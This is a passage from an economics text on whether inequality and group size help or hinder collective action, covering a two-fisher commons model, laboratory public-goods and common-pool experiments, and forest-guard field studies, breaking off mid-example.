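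Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan (1996), in *Inequality and Conservation on the Local Commons*, found a similar U shape without an investment race. Two fishers share a bay for two seasons. Suppose it holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave after the first season quadruples before the second. They own 400 boats between them. Each boat can land one tonne a season, and if there are fewer tonnes than boats at sea, the boats share the catch equally. Both fishers send out every boat in the second season because nothing follows it, so their only decision is how many to send out in the first. The pair does best by sending none in the first season and landing 400 tonnes in the second.

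Suppose the other fisher waits. A fisher with 200 boats gets 200 tonnes by also waiting and at most 100 by fishing at once, so this fisher waits. A fisher with 90 boats gets 90 tonnes by waiting. By fishing at once, this fisher lands 90 tonnes, then catches 9 more after the remaining 10 grow to 40, for a total of 99. The smaller fisher therefore does not wait. The dividing line is 100 boats, which is the total number of boats divided by the growth factor (400 / 4).

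If the larger fisher, with 310 boats, waits, 10 tonnes survive and grow to 40, of which it catches 31. If it fishes at once, it catches 77.5 of the original 100 tonnes. Both therefore fish at once, and nothing is left to grow. If the smaller fisher has 75 boats or fewer, at least 25 tonnes survive when the larger fisher waits, and the larger fisher does at least as well by waiting alone as by fishing at once. This second threshold is the initial stock times (growth factor − 1) / growth factor.

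| Boats | Who fishes in the first season | Catch of the larger fisher | Catch of the smaller fisher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | Neither | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 300 and 100 | Neither | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 310 and 90 | Both | 77.5 | 22.5 | 100 |
| 350 and 50 | The smaller | 175 | 75 | 250 |
| 380 and 20 | The smaller | 304 | 36 | 340 |
| 400 and 0 | Neither | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The total stays at its best until the smaller fisher has fewer than 100 boats, then drops to a quarter of that level. As the smaller fisher's fleet shrinks further, it can do less damage, so the total rises again. This rise is Olson's effect, but it begins only after inequality has caused the drop.

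Equality does not guarantee conservation in this model, because a fisher who expects the other to empty the bay gains nothing by waiting. Both could therefore fish immediately in the first two rows as well. Equal fishers can all agree to wait only if the stock grows by a factor at least as large as their number, so at most four could conserve this bay. With only two seasons, the fishers also cannot punish one another later, as players in an indefinitely repeated game can.

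### Finding a rule that everyone accepts

A rule against fishing in the first season would bring the catch back to 400 tonnes in every row of the table, but the fishers may not both want it. If they follow the rule and then fish with all their boats, both gain when the split is 310 and 90. When it is 350 and 50, the smaller fisher would land 50 tonnes instead of 75, and so would object.

They could instead divide the second season's catch equally, as some Philippine fishers do with each day's catch, so that each gets 200 tonnes. The larger fisher would accept this with 350 boats, which would bring in 175 tonnes without an agreement, but not with 380, which would bring in 304. When the fishers have 380 and 20 boats, each of the two simple rules makes one of them worse off, even though there are 60 more tonnes to share. An agreement would have to give the larger fisher between 304 and 364 tonnes,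 and the two would have to settle on a figure in that range and trust each other to respect it.

Baland and Platteau (1998), in *Wealth Inequality and Efficiency in the Commons, Part II*, considered regulation in general and concluded that when regulators have only imperfect instruments, inequality amplifies the difference between what some users gain and others lose. Baland and Platteau (1999), in *The Ambiguous Impact of Inequality on Local Resource Management*, added that inequality therefore tends to make the available schemes less acceptable.

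Their standard example of an imperfect instrument is a uniform quota, which sets the same limit for everyone. Economists blamed such a quota for blocking agreement among Texas shrimp fishers. FAO's *The distributive effects of regulating common property*, an online section of Baland and Platteau's 1996 book, describes a case with two users, one of whom gets twice the private value from the same effort. The uniform quota that maximizes their combined payoff cuts the more efficient user's payoff from 0.52 to 0.32. When the two users are nearly alike, both gain from regulation.

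### What decides the sign

Wealth inequality changes the supply of a public good when it changes who contributes. Whether a rich contributor can then make up for the others depends on how easily one person's effort can replace another's.

Cooperation over a common-pool resource also depends on who can leave. Suppose each of the two fishers could earn the equivalent of 60 tonnes elsewhere in the second season. Either could then empty the bay and leave, so waiting is worthwhile only for an owner of at least 160 boats, instead of 100. If the outside income is worth 120 tonnes, even two equal fishers empty the bay. A fixed outside income tempts the poorer fisher first, because it is large compared with the catch from a few boats.

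But sometimes only the rich can leave. An owner of 250 boats who could earn 200 elsewhere makes 300 by emptying the bay and moving on, but only 250 by waiting. The neighbour with 150 boats and nowhere else to go would have waited. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan cite cases of both kinds from Senegal. A nationwide religious organisation, which could open new land elsewhere, cleared a forest for groundnuts and exhausted the soil. Refugees from Guinea, who were often landless, overcut trees to make charcoal.

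The outcome also depends on whether the winners can compensate the losers. If the larger fisher has 310 boats and the smaller has 90, the larger could give the smaller ten boats, which would make conservation possible and raise the larger fisher's catch from 77.5 tonnes to 300. Power can replace compensation. If the split were 350 and 50 and the larger fisher could confiscate whatever the smaller one landed in the first season, the bay would again yield 400 tonnes, but the smaller fisher's catch would drop from 75 tonnes to 50.

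Compensation is harder when only the users know their skills and means. According to FAO, the economist John Roemer proved that no scheme can then at once be efficient, leave everybody better off than under open access, and give users a reason to report these truthfully.

Users may also not know in advance who will lose. In another of FAO's examples, a reform cuts the number of users from 100 to 60 and raises income per user from 10 to 20. Thirty users know they will stay. The other seventy each have a 30 in 70 chance of getting 20, an average of 8.6, which is less than their current 10. They therefore vote against the reform, although once it was in place the sixty who stayed would vote to keep it. Total income would rise from 1,000 to 1,200, enough for the sixty to pay every excluded user the old income of 10 and still have about 13 each. If the promise of this payment were credible, the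 seventy would have no reason to vote against the reform.

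## Laboratory experiments on group size

Olson's critics showed in theory that a larger group may do better or worse than a small one, depending on how each member's return changes as the group grows. Outside the laboratory, group size and each member's return usually change together, but an experimenter can fix one and vary the other. Most of the evidence comes from the linear public-goods game, which the same group typically plays for ten rounds. The usual measure of cooperation is the average contribution as a percentage of the endowment.

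### Four players and ten

For *Group size effects in public goods provision*, Isaac and Walker ran groups of four and ten with a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.3 or 0.75. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2015), in *Cooperation in small groups*, calculated these average contributions from the original data:

| Players | MPCR 0.3 | MPCR 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 50% |
| 10 | 29% | 46% |

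With the MPCR fixed at 0.3, groups of ten contributed more than twice as much as groups of four. At 0.75, the two sizes contributed about equally. But if the total return to the group is held fixed at 3 tokens per token contributed, by comparing four players at an MPCR of 0.75 with ten at 0.3, contributions fall from 50 to 29 per cent as the group grows. Larger groups can therefore appear either more or less cooperative in the same data, depending on whether the MPCR or the total return is held fixed.

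### Groups of 40 and 100

One objection to these results was that ten people are too few to behave like a large group. Isaac and colleagues responded by testing groups of up to 100. Few laboratories could seat so many, so most of the 1,908 students took part by logging on to a computer once every few days, and earned credit towards a course grade instead of cash. Anyone who missed a round contributed nothing by default.

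| Players | MPCR 0.3 | MPCR 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 43% |
| 10 | 26% | 44% |
| 40 | 44% | 39% |
| 100 | 40% | 38% |

At a marginal per capita return of 0.3, groups of the two largest sizes contributed more than twice as much as groups of four. At 0.75, group size made no significant difference. Three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session contributed even more than those playing for credit, so the use of credit and multiple sessions does not explain the result.

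Isaac and colleagues then cut the marginal per capita return (MPCR) to 0.03 for groups of 40. Each token contributed returned 1.2 tokens to the group, the same as with four players and an MPCR of 0.3, and contributions were about as low as in those small groups. Only one of the groups of 40 played for cash at this MPCR, and its contributions fell to about 5 per cent by the fifth round and to zero in the tenth.

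Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, ran the game online with 1,110 people from the general population instead of students. They held the MPCR at 0.3 and compared groups of 10, 40 and 100. According to the summary published with their data, *Group Size and the (In)Efficiency of Pure Public Good Provision [Dataset]*, the gain in efficiency was 6 per cent for a fourfold increase in size and 10 per cent for a tenfold one. Efficiency rose because contributors gave more, not because more people contributed, and the gain appeared only as the rounds went on.

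An MPCR of 0.3 is still generous for a large group. A person who gives a euro to a cause with 100 beneficiaries seldom gets 30 cents of it back. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, therefore went down to 0.02, where a contributor gives up a euro and gets back two cents. They linked laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 people could play at once for cash, and ran eight groups of each kind for ten rounds. These are the average contributions over all rounds, for the thirteen combinations of size and MPCR they tried in this way:

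| Players | MPCR 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | – | – | – | – | 26.9% |
| 20 | – | – | 12.0% | – | – |
| 30 | – | 10.3% | 19.5% | 25.6% | – |
| 40 | – | 15.5% | 19.0% | 30.6% | – |
| 60 | 11.1% | 20.2% | 26.0% | – | – |
| 100 | 13.4% | 22.8% | – | – | – |

Contributions rise with group size almost everywhere when the MPCR is fixed, as it is down each column. But groups of at least 20 contribute similar shares when the total return is the same. Each token returns a total of 1.2 to a group of 20 with an MPCR of 0.06, a group of 30 with 0.04 and a group of 60 with 0.02, and these groups contributed 12, 10 and 11 per cent respectively. At a total return of 3.6, groups of 30 and 60 both contributed about 26 per cent.

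Weimann and colleagues concluded that their results contradict Olson, which is right if Olson's claim is that a large group without selective incentives gets nothing. Their conclusion that large groups provide a public good in the same way as small ones is too strong. It rests mainly on the similarity between groups of 100 with a per-person return of 0.04 and groups of eight with a per-person return of 0.25, but the total return is 4 in the larger groups and 2 in the smaller ones. When the total return was 2 in both, the groups of 100 contributed 13 per cent and the groups of eight 27 per cent. By the tenth round, contributions had fallen to 4 and 13 per cent.

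### Holding the total return fixed

Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, tested both cases with people recruited from the same online labour market, who each decided only once. In a public-goods game with the MPCR fixed at 0.5, groups of 40 contributed more than groups of four. In the other game, a player could pay 10 cents to give the other players 30 cents to share equally, so a single partner received all 30 cents, while in a group of eleven the other ten received 3 cents each. People cooperated less in groups of eleven than in pairs, although the total benefit was the same.

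Nosenzo and colleagues describe two repeated-game experiments from the 1970s in which larger groups also cooperated less. One compared groups of two and three players, and the other compared groups of three, six and nine. Both kept the cost of cooperating and its benefit to the whole group the same across group sizes.

The pattern is not perfect. Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, took CORE Econ's four-player game, in which each player has 20 tokens, and played it once with 820 Americans. They then enlarged the group in two ways:

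| Players | Average contribution, MPCR fixed at 0.4 | Average contribution, total return fixed at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.6 tokens | 13.6 tokens |
| 20 | 14.1 tokens | 11.0 tokens |
| 40 | 13.2 tokens | 12.7 tokens |

Only the groups of 20 with a fixed total return differed significantly from the groups of four. There is no obvious reason why 20 players would find cooperation harder than 40 would. Low stakes may have made the result less clear, since each token gave only a 0.05 per cent chance of a two-dollar bonus, so a whole endowment was worth about two cents.

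A more serious exception comes from Nosenzo and colleagues' own experiment, in which 364 students played for ten rounds in groups of two, three, four or eight. With the MPCR at 0.3, groups of eight contributed 23 per cent and groups of four 11 per cent, as the earlier studies would suggest. With the MPCR at 0.75, groups of two contributed 72 per cent, groups of three 55 per cent, groups of four 65 per cent and groups of eight 49 per cent. Full cooperation would have given each member of a group of eight 120 tokens a round, against 30 in a pair, yet the larger groups all contributed a smaller share than pairs did.

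When the MPCR was high, contributions started at 71 to 77 per cent in groups of every size. They then held fairly steady in pairs until the last round, but fell quickly in groups of eight. One explanation is that a single free rider discourages everybody else. If one person in five is a committed free rider, 64 per cent of pairs have none, but only 17 per cent of groups of eight. Groups with a low MPCR have less cooperation to lose, so the larger total gain in bigger groups can outweigh this effect.

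Nosenzo and colleagues report a meta-analysis by Zelmer (2003), which combined 27 experiments with linear public-goods games and found that larger groups contributed more. The effect was moderate and significant only at the 10 per cent level. A single pooled estimate like this is hard to use because it averages games in which size helps a great deal with games in which it does nothing or hurts.

### Why contributions do not collapse

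In the thirteen designs that Weimann and colleagues ran through linked laboratories, people contributed between 25 and 42 per cent of their endowment in the first round, then reduced their contributions by 2 to 4 per cent of the endowment each round. The decline looked similar in groups of eight and groups of 100.

Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. They start out hoping that the rest of the group will contribute, then give less when they find that others have given less than they did. This process depends little on the number of players, because each player learned the group's average contribution after every round, and matching an average is as easy with 99 other people as with seven.

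Beliefs about others may also explain some of the differences between group sizes. When Wu and colleagues held the total return fixed, members of groups of 20 expected the others to give 9.6 tokens on average, compared with 11.5 in groups of four, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the drop in contributions. But participants reported their expectations after choosing their own contributions, so those who had kept most of their tokens may have justified this to themselves by assuming that others had done the same.

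Weimann and colleagues proposed that it also matters how obvious it is that everybody gains if everybody contributes. They measured this as the MPCR minus 1/N, which is the MPCR at which a group of N players just breaks even. If the MPCR stays fixed, the difference grows with the group. If the total return R stays fixed, the MPCR is R/N and the difference is (R − 1)/N, which shrinks as the group grows. With R at 2, it falls from 0.125 for eight players to 0.01 for 100.

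The measure predicts that 100 players with a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.02 will behave like 20 players with an MPCR of 0.06, because in both cases the MPCR is 0.01 higher than one divided by the group size. They contributed 13 and 12 per cent. A version of the measure that allows for diminishing effects fitted the data best in eight of the twelve regressions that Weimann and colleagues ran. The main alternative measure was the smallest number of contributors who would gain by contributing together, as a share of the group. With an MPCR of 0.3, that number is four, which is everyone in a group of four but only a tenth of a group of 40. With an MPCR of 0.03, it is 34 of the 40. This alternative explained individuals' first-round choices better. Neither measure shows what the players noticed, since both are calculated from the rules of the game.

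Isaac and colleagues thought that people might also contribute early to encourage others. They gave groups of ten an MPCR of 0.3 and more rounds than usual. Contributions fell from 58 to 7 per cent over 40 rounds, and from 51 to 19 per cent over 60. Players cut back more slowly when they had more rounds left, as one would expect if they were trying to keep cooperation going. Weimann and colleagues doubted this explanation for large groups, because hardly anybody would notice one person's signal among 100.

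### Shared resources, thresholds and weakest links

In the linear game, a theory that assumes selfish players predicts no cooperation at any group size, so any effect of size comes from people departing from that theory. In a common-pool resource game, the same theory predicts that larger groups do worse. Suppose that each boat-day (one boat fishing for one day) nets 90 fish, minus one for every boat-day that all the fishers together put in. A sole owner would fish for 45 boat-days and net 2,025 fish. Two selfish fishers would put in 60 between them and net 1,800. Eight would net 800 and a hundred only about 80, because in a larger group each fisher takes less account of the damage to the total catch.

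Firms that choose how much to produce face the same kind of problem when extra output lowers the price. In the experimental markets that Nosenzo and colleagues review, pairs of firms produced less than theory predicts for selfish firms, while firms in larger markets tended to produce more. The number of firms therefore had a larger effect than the theory predicts.

Threshold goods are different because contributions beyond some point are wasted. *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* gives the example of a hospital that needs 50 litres of blood after a terror attack and has no use for more. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, tested such a game with 1,195 people in groups of 3 to 100. Cooperating cost 10 cents. Each of the first ten cooperators added 5 cents to every member's payoff, and any further cooperators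 added nothing.

The proportion who cooperated rose by about 1.9 percentage points for each extra member up to a size of 15, then fell by about 0.18 points per member. Capraro and Barcelo concluded that intermediate groups cooperate most. The exact shape is uncertain, because a single smooth curve did not fit significantly and they chose 15 as the turning point after seeing that cooperation peaked there. The fall is also not necessarily a failure, because a group of 100 needs only ten cooperators and each additional one pays 10 cents without adding any benefit.

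Large groups fail most clearly in weakest-link games, where the lowest individual contribution determines what the group gets. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil asked each player to choose an effort from 1 to 7. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. If all chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if all chose 1, each earned 70 cents. Any effort level is a Nash equilibrium if everyone chooses it, so players who expect the others to choose 7 have no reason to free ride.

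In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest effort fell to 1 within four rounds and stayed there. Nearly all pairs that stayed together reached 7. Even slight doubt about what others will choose could explain the difference. Suppose each of the other players has a 90 per cent chance of choosing 7 and otherwise chooses 1. In a pair, choosing 7 earns $1.18 on average. In a group of 15, it earns 37 cents, because the chance that all fourteen others choose 7 is only 23 per cent. Choosing 1 earns 70 cents for certain in either case.

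### Free organisation and free information

These experiments identify causes because experimenters decide who plays in which group and set the costs and returns. A difference between groups of eight and groups of 100 therefore does not come from the kind of people who join large groups. To check that linking the laboratories had not changed behaviour, Weimann and colleagues also ran groups of eight both within one laboratory and across all four.

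But the experimenter does much of the organising that Olson thought would defeat a large group, and the players learn without any effort what the group has contributed. In a second study of 1,132 people, Wu and colleagues found that the chance to punish others or to choose partners by reputation raised cooperation in groups of 4, 20 and 40. Here too, the experimenter supplied information that members of a real group of 40 would have to gather for themselves.

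The linear game also takes away the advantages of small groups. No player gains by contributing alone, and players are anonymous, whereas Olson expected members of a small group to know one another and care what the others think. Weimann and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that letting players talk face to face raises contributions considerably. The experiments therefore probably understate how much better small groups do in practice.

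The stakes are also small. Participants in Weimann and colleagues' first series of experiments earned about 15 euros for 90 minutes. Many people stopped taking part when it required a little more effort. In Isaac and colleagues' groups of 100, between 35 and 45 per cent of members failed to enter a decision in each of the last five rounds, although this only required visiting a computer.

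## Laboratory experiments with unequal players

In the experiments on group size, every member of a group had the same endowment and the same return from the pot. Other experimenters keep the group small and give its members unequal endowments, returns, productivity or power to punish. They test whether unequal groups contribute less than equal ones, and which members contribute.

### Unequal endowments

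In *Income and wealth heterogeneity in the voluntary provision of linear public goods*, Buckley and Croson (2006) put 36 people into groups of four for ten rounds, with a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.5. Two members of each group received 25 tokens a round and the other two received 50, and everybody knew this. Rich and poor gave about the same number of tokens, so the poor gave a larger share of their endowment, by 11 percentage points. This contradicts the predictions that the rich will give more tokens than the poor if people care about others' earnings, and a larger share of their endowment if people dislike unequal earnings.

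Buckley and Croson write that this behaviour made inequality worse, but it barely did. When everybody gives the same amount, the gap in earnings stays at 25 tokens a round, the same as the gap in endowments. It would have shrunk to 15 if the poor had given 10 tokens and the rich 20.

Their explanation is that each player felt obliged to give a quarter of the group's total, whatever their income. For every token a player gave below the group's average, their next gift rose by about 0.56 tokens. But people whose gifts varied randomly would also tend to give more after an unusually small gift, so this is weak evidence of a norm. Equal giving is also not universal, since secondary-school students in South Africa who played a similar game gave the same fraction of their endowment whether it was high or low.

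Experiments disagree about how unequal endowments affect the group's total contribution. In *The impact of endowment heterogeneity and origin on public good contributions*, Cherry, Kroll and Shogren (2005) had strangers play a linear public goods game once, and unequal groups gave less than equal ones. In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, Reuben and Riedl (2008) list two experiments in which unequal endowments lowered contributions, two in which they raised them and two in which they made no difference.

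Even this tally is uncertain. It counts Buckley and Croson's experiment as showing a positive effect, although their main result concerns who gave, and they ran only six equal groups for comparison. It counts a 1999 experiment by Chan, Mestelman and colleagues, *Heterogeneity and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, as showing no effect, but Buckley and Croson report that the unequal groups in that experiment gave more.

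The results disagree partly because the experiments used different types of game. Chan and colleagues used a non-linear game, in which the return on a token depends on how many are already in the pot. Selfish players then have a reason to give something, and rich ones may have a reason to give more. The group's earlier experiment, from 1996, found that greater inequality raised contributions, as Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's theory predicts when transfers are large enough to change who gives. In a linear game, a selfish player gives nothing at any income, so the effect of inequality depends entirely on what people think they owe one another.

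### The test of privileged groups

Reuben and Riedl also directly tested Olson's claim about privileged groups. Groups of three played ten rounds, and each player received 20 tokens per round. In equal groups, everyone had an MPCR of 0.5. In privileged groups, one randomly chosen member had an MPCR of 1.5, and so made a net gain of half a token on each token they contributed, even if nobody else gave anything. Olson's theory predicts that this member will give all 20 tokens and the other two will give nothing.

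Some groups of each kind could also punish. After seeing what the others had given, a member could pay one token to take three from somebody else. These are the averages per round:

| | Equal groups | Privileged groups | Equal groups, with punishment | Privileged groups, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's contribution, out of 60 | 12.6 | 26.0 | 47.2 | 37.1 |
| Contribution of the high-benefit member | – | 17.0 | – | 18.4 |
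| Contribution of each other member | 4.2 | 4.5 | 15.7 | 9.3 |
| Earnings of the high-benefit member | – | 42.0 | – | 52.4 |
| Earnings of each other member | 22.1 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 24.2 |

Without punishment, the results roughly matched Olson's theory. Privileged groups gave twice as much as equal groups, and nearly all of the difference came from the high-benefit member. By the last round, privileged groups gave 20.4 tokens in total.

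The high-benefit members gave 17 tokens instead of the 20 that Olson's reasoning implied, and gave less after rounds in which the others had given little. Each token they withheld reduced their own earnings and those of each other member by half a token. Olson had doubted that a large member would carry out a threat to provide less, but some high-benefit members were willing to give less despite the loss.

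Punishment nearly quadrupled contributions in equal groups but raised them by less than half in privileged ones. High-benefit members punished about as much as anyone else, but their punishment bore little relation to how much the others had given. After being punished, the other members who had given nothing raised their next contribution only about half as much as people in equal groups did. They may have felt that they owed nothing to someone who profited from giving. Punishment also moved income towards the high-benefit member, whose earnings rose by 10 tokens while each of the others lost 4.

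The experiment was small, with 81 people and six to eight groups of each kind. The gap between 47.2 and 37.1 is not statistically significant, so privileged groups did not clearly do worse than equal ones when punishment was possible. There is firmer evidence that having a privileged member stopped being an advantage.

### Which rule a group enforces

People who differ can disagree about what a fair contribution is. Five years later, in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, Reuben and Riedl asked 225 students who were not playing what each group member should give. They then had 210 others play in groups of three, with and without punishment. One member of each unequal group had an advantage. The table shows how many of the students surveyed thought everybody should give the maximum, and how many tokens players gave. Where there are two numbers,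 the second is for the member with the advantage.

| Group | Thought all should give the maximum | Tokens given | Tokens given, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equals with 20 tokens | 59% | 4.2 | 16.2 |
| One has 40 tokens, but may give only 20 | 50% | 6.8 and 9.4 | 15.7 and 15.3 |
| One has 40 tokens and may give them all | 39% | 7.5 and 9.1 | 15.4 and 28.3 |
| One has an MPCR of 0.75 instead of 0.5 | 31% | 8.6 and 9.9 | 12.2 and 14.6 |

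Without punishment, these opinions made little difference, since contributions in all four kinds of group fell towards zero. With punishment, about 40 per cent of groups of every kind reached full contribution in at least half the rounds. (The equal groups without punishment have the same average and the same number of members as those in the earlier experiment, so the two studies seem to share some data.)

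Reuben and Riedl then used the record of who punished whom to infer which rule members of the less successful groups were enforcing. When one member had 40 tokens and could give them all, the rich member and the others both punished as if the rich member should give about twice as much as the others. When the rich member could give only 20, they enforced equal contributions, although the rich member still had 20 tokens to spare. They therefore mostly agreed on a rule, even though it depended on a limit the experimenters had set.

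Members with different returns enforced different rules, each favouring their own side. The member with the higher return punished as if everybody should give the same, while the other two punished as if that member should give twice as much as each of them, which would have equalised earnings. This evidence is less secure, because the disagreement shrinks when the estimate includes the groups that reached full contribution. It fits the survey, however, in which students disagreed most about this kind of group. When one member had already fallen short, 29 per cent of their answers equalised earnings, 24 per cent made contributions proportional to returns and 16 per cent made them equal.

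In both studies, each member could spend at most ten tokens on punishing any other member. Reuben and Riedl set this limit so that high earners would not have more power to punish, as wealthy people often do outside the laboratory. They report an experiment by Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) that varied this power directly by making some members' punishment more effective than others'. Cooperation was no lower than in equal groups with the same average effectiveness. This suggests that a group in which one member's token destroys five tokens and the other two members' tokens destroy two each should do as well as a group in which everybody's token destroys three. But the result does not show how a group fares when its strongest member also has the most to gain from free riding.

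### Rich players who are also productive

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, varied both endowment and productivity, which is how much each token a player contributes adds to the pot. In their experiment, two players split the pot equally, and after each round there may be another. Suppose both players threaten, as in the earlier repeated game, to stop contributing for good after a single failure. Player 1 has no reason to stop if

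δ × r₂e₂ / 2 ≥ (1 − r₁ / 2) × e₁

where e is a player's endowment, r is productivity and δ is the chance of another round. The right-hand side is what player 1 saves by keeping the endowment this round. The left-hand side is what the partner's next contribution would be worth to player 1, multiplied by the chance that there is a next round. The same must hold for player 2. Hauser and colleagues proved that if this threat cannot sustain full cooperation, nothing else can.

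The table applies the condition to their five treatments. The last column is the smallest δ at which both players have a reason to continue.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Each player's payoff if both give everything | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 80 | 25% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 80 | 75% |
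| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 80 | 37% |
| Aligned inequality | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 87.5 | 23% |
| Misaligned inequality | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 72.5 | Impossible |

Unequal endowments alone make cooperation harder, because the rich player gains more by keeping tokens and loses less if the partner stops giving. If both players have a productivity of 1.6, full cooperation becomes impossible once one player holds more than 80 of the 100 tokens, however long the game lasts.

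Unequal productivities also make cooperation harder when endowments are equal, because the less productive player gives up more with each token. Moving tokens to the more productive player solves this, because the less productive player then has less to withhold and the partner's contribution becomes more valuable. In the misaligned treatment, as in Wang and colleagues' example, full cooperation would leave the rich player worse off than no cooperation, so no future benefit can make cooperating worthwhile.

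Hauser and colleagues tested this with 436 people recruited online, who played in pairs for at least 20 rounds, after which each further round had a 50 per cent chance. Aligned pairs contributed much more than misaligned pairs and generated the largest surplus of all five treatments. Their surplus exceeded that of misaligned pairs partly because full contribution yields 175 tokens in an aligned pair and only 145 in a misaligned one, and partly because they contributed more. Most rich players in aligned pairs gave the same fraction of their endowment as their partners, and therefore three times as many tokens. In misaligned pairs, the rich player often gave only as many tokens as the partner.

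In Hauser and colleagues' simulations, cooperation lasted when players adopted a rule that recovers from mistakes, unlike the threat never to contribute again. Under this rule, a player gives everything if both players gave the same fraction in the previous round, and nothing otherwise. After a mistake, both give nothing for one round. Since they have then given the same fraction, both give everything in the next round.

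How unequal endowments should be depends on whether the group wants a higher total payoff or cooperation that is harder to break. Hubner, Staab and colleagues (2024) examined this question in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*. The two aims conflict even in the two-player game. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, cooperation is hardest to break when the more productive player holds about 69 of the 100 tokens. Full contribution then yields 171 tokens, and cooperation survives if the chance of another round is at least 17 per cent. If that player holds 86 tokens, full contribution yields 182, but cooperation needs a 47 per cent chance of another round.

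### Rich and poor facing a shared loss

Some groups must reach a target to avoid a disaster, as countries must if they are to prevent dangerous climate change. Suppose three rich players have 40 tokens each and three poor players have 20 each. Together they must contribute 60, or else each of them may lose everything they have left. They could divide the cost in at least three ways:

- Everybody pays 10, which takes a quarter of a rich player's tokens and half of a poor player's.
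- Everybody pays a third of what they have.
- Each rich player pays 20 and the poor pay nothing, so all six end up with 20.

A player whose payment is needed to reach the target gains by paying if the fraction of their tokens they must pay is smaller than the chance of disaster. When disaster is 90 per cent likely, all three divisions are Nash equilibria, and the players only have to agree on one. When it is 40 per cent likely, both the poor and the rich would do better to risk disaster than to pay half their tokens, so only the proportional division remains an equilibrium. A smaller risk therefore leaves an unequal group fewer divisions to agree on, whereas six equal players would each pay a third.

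Experiments in which groups try to reach a target have given mixed results. Buckley and Croson describe one by Rapoport and Suleiman (1993) in which unequally endowed groups reached the target less often, although rich and poor gave the same percentage of their endowments. Croson and Marks (2001) found no significant effect of unequal endowments. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) framed their game as avoiding disastrous climate change, and unequal endowments made groups less likely to succeed. Hauser and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that unequal players may disagree about which cooperative outcome is fair.

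### Unequal users of a shared resource

The same disagreement arises when people have to take less instead of giving more. In the fishing example from the previous section, each boat-day nets 90 fish minus one for every boat-day that all the fishers put in, and the best total is 45 boat-days. Suppose the smaller of two fishers has the capacity for only 20. If both are selfish, the smaller one uses all 20 and the larger one fishes for 35. They could cut back in several ways:

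| Rule | Larger fisher's catch | Smaller fisher's catch |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,225 | 700 |
| Each fishes 5 boat-days fewer | 1,350 | 675 |
| Each cuts back by the same percentage, to 45 in all | 1,289 | 736 |
| Neither may fish more than 22.5 boat-days | 1,069 | 950 |

Only the percentage cut makes both fishers better off, and they have to talk to find it. Buckley and Croson report that Hackett, Schlager and Walker (1994) found that open communication raised players' earnings in a common-pool resource game. The players had unequal endowments, but only within the game.

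Cardenas studied existing inequality in the laboratory by inviting villagers in rural Colombia who knew one another and one another's wealth. Reuben and Riedl report his finding (published in 2003) that communication increased cooperation less when the villagers' real incomes were more unequal. Buckley and Croson describe two related papers in which groups with more unequal wealth also cooperated less. Cardenas did not assign wealth at random, so unequal groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much their members trusted one another. But his villagers had a history of dealing with one another, which is missing when laboratory players have just been given different numbers of tokens.

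### Earned wealth and hidden wealth

People might be less willing to share money they have earned than money given to them by an experimenter. Cherry and colleagues found no significant difference in their linear game. Kroll, Cherry and Shogren (2007), in *The impact of endowment heterogeneity and origin on contributions*, pointed out that a linear game is poorly suited to detecting one, because both the selfish outcome and the best outcome for the group treat everybody alike. They instead used a best-shot game, in which only the largest contribution counts and the players have to work out who should make it. Their results suggested that the origin of wealth might matter in that game.

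What players know about one another's wealth also affects how much they give. Buckley and Croson report that Anderson and colleagues (2003) made players unequal only through the fee they received for turning up, which did not affect the game itself. Groups gave less when the fees differed and everyone knew it.

In an experiment by Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2019), *Invisible inequality leads to punishing the poor and rewarding the rich*, players punished the poor and rewarded the rich when they could not see how much each person had. A poor player who gives 10 tokens out of 20 makes a larger sacrifice than a rich player who gives 15 out of 50, but looks less generous to anyone who sees only the contributions. Reuben and Riedl's groups could enforce contributions in proportion to endowments because the screen showed every member's endowment.

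## Field studies of group size in forests and irrigation

In the laboratory, the experimenter records every contribution and reports it to the players for free. Villagers who share a forest have to watch it themselves or pay somebody to do so, and each household's share of the work or expense depends on how many households there are.

### Paying for a forest guard

In *Group Size and Collective Action* (2001), the political scientist Arun Agrawal and the economist Sanjeev Goyal built a theory around this cost. They had studied forest councils in Kumaon, a hill region of northern India. Villagers there make their own rules for using the forest and need guards to enforce them. A guard has to be hired for some minimum time, however small the village, so very small groups cannot afford one. Large groups can easily pay the wage, but they also have to exclude people who break the rules or don't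 pay, and the cost of excluding them rises faster than the number of households.

Suppose a guarded forest is worth 20 a year to each household, and the shortest contract a guard will accept costs 600. Suppose also that excluding rule-breakers costs the group 0.1 times the square of the number of households, because each household has to recognise and check on all the others.

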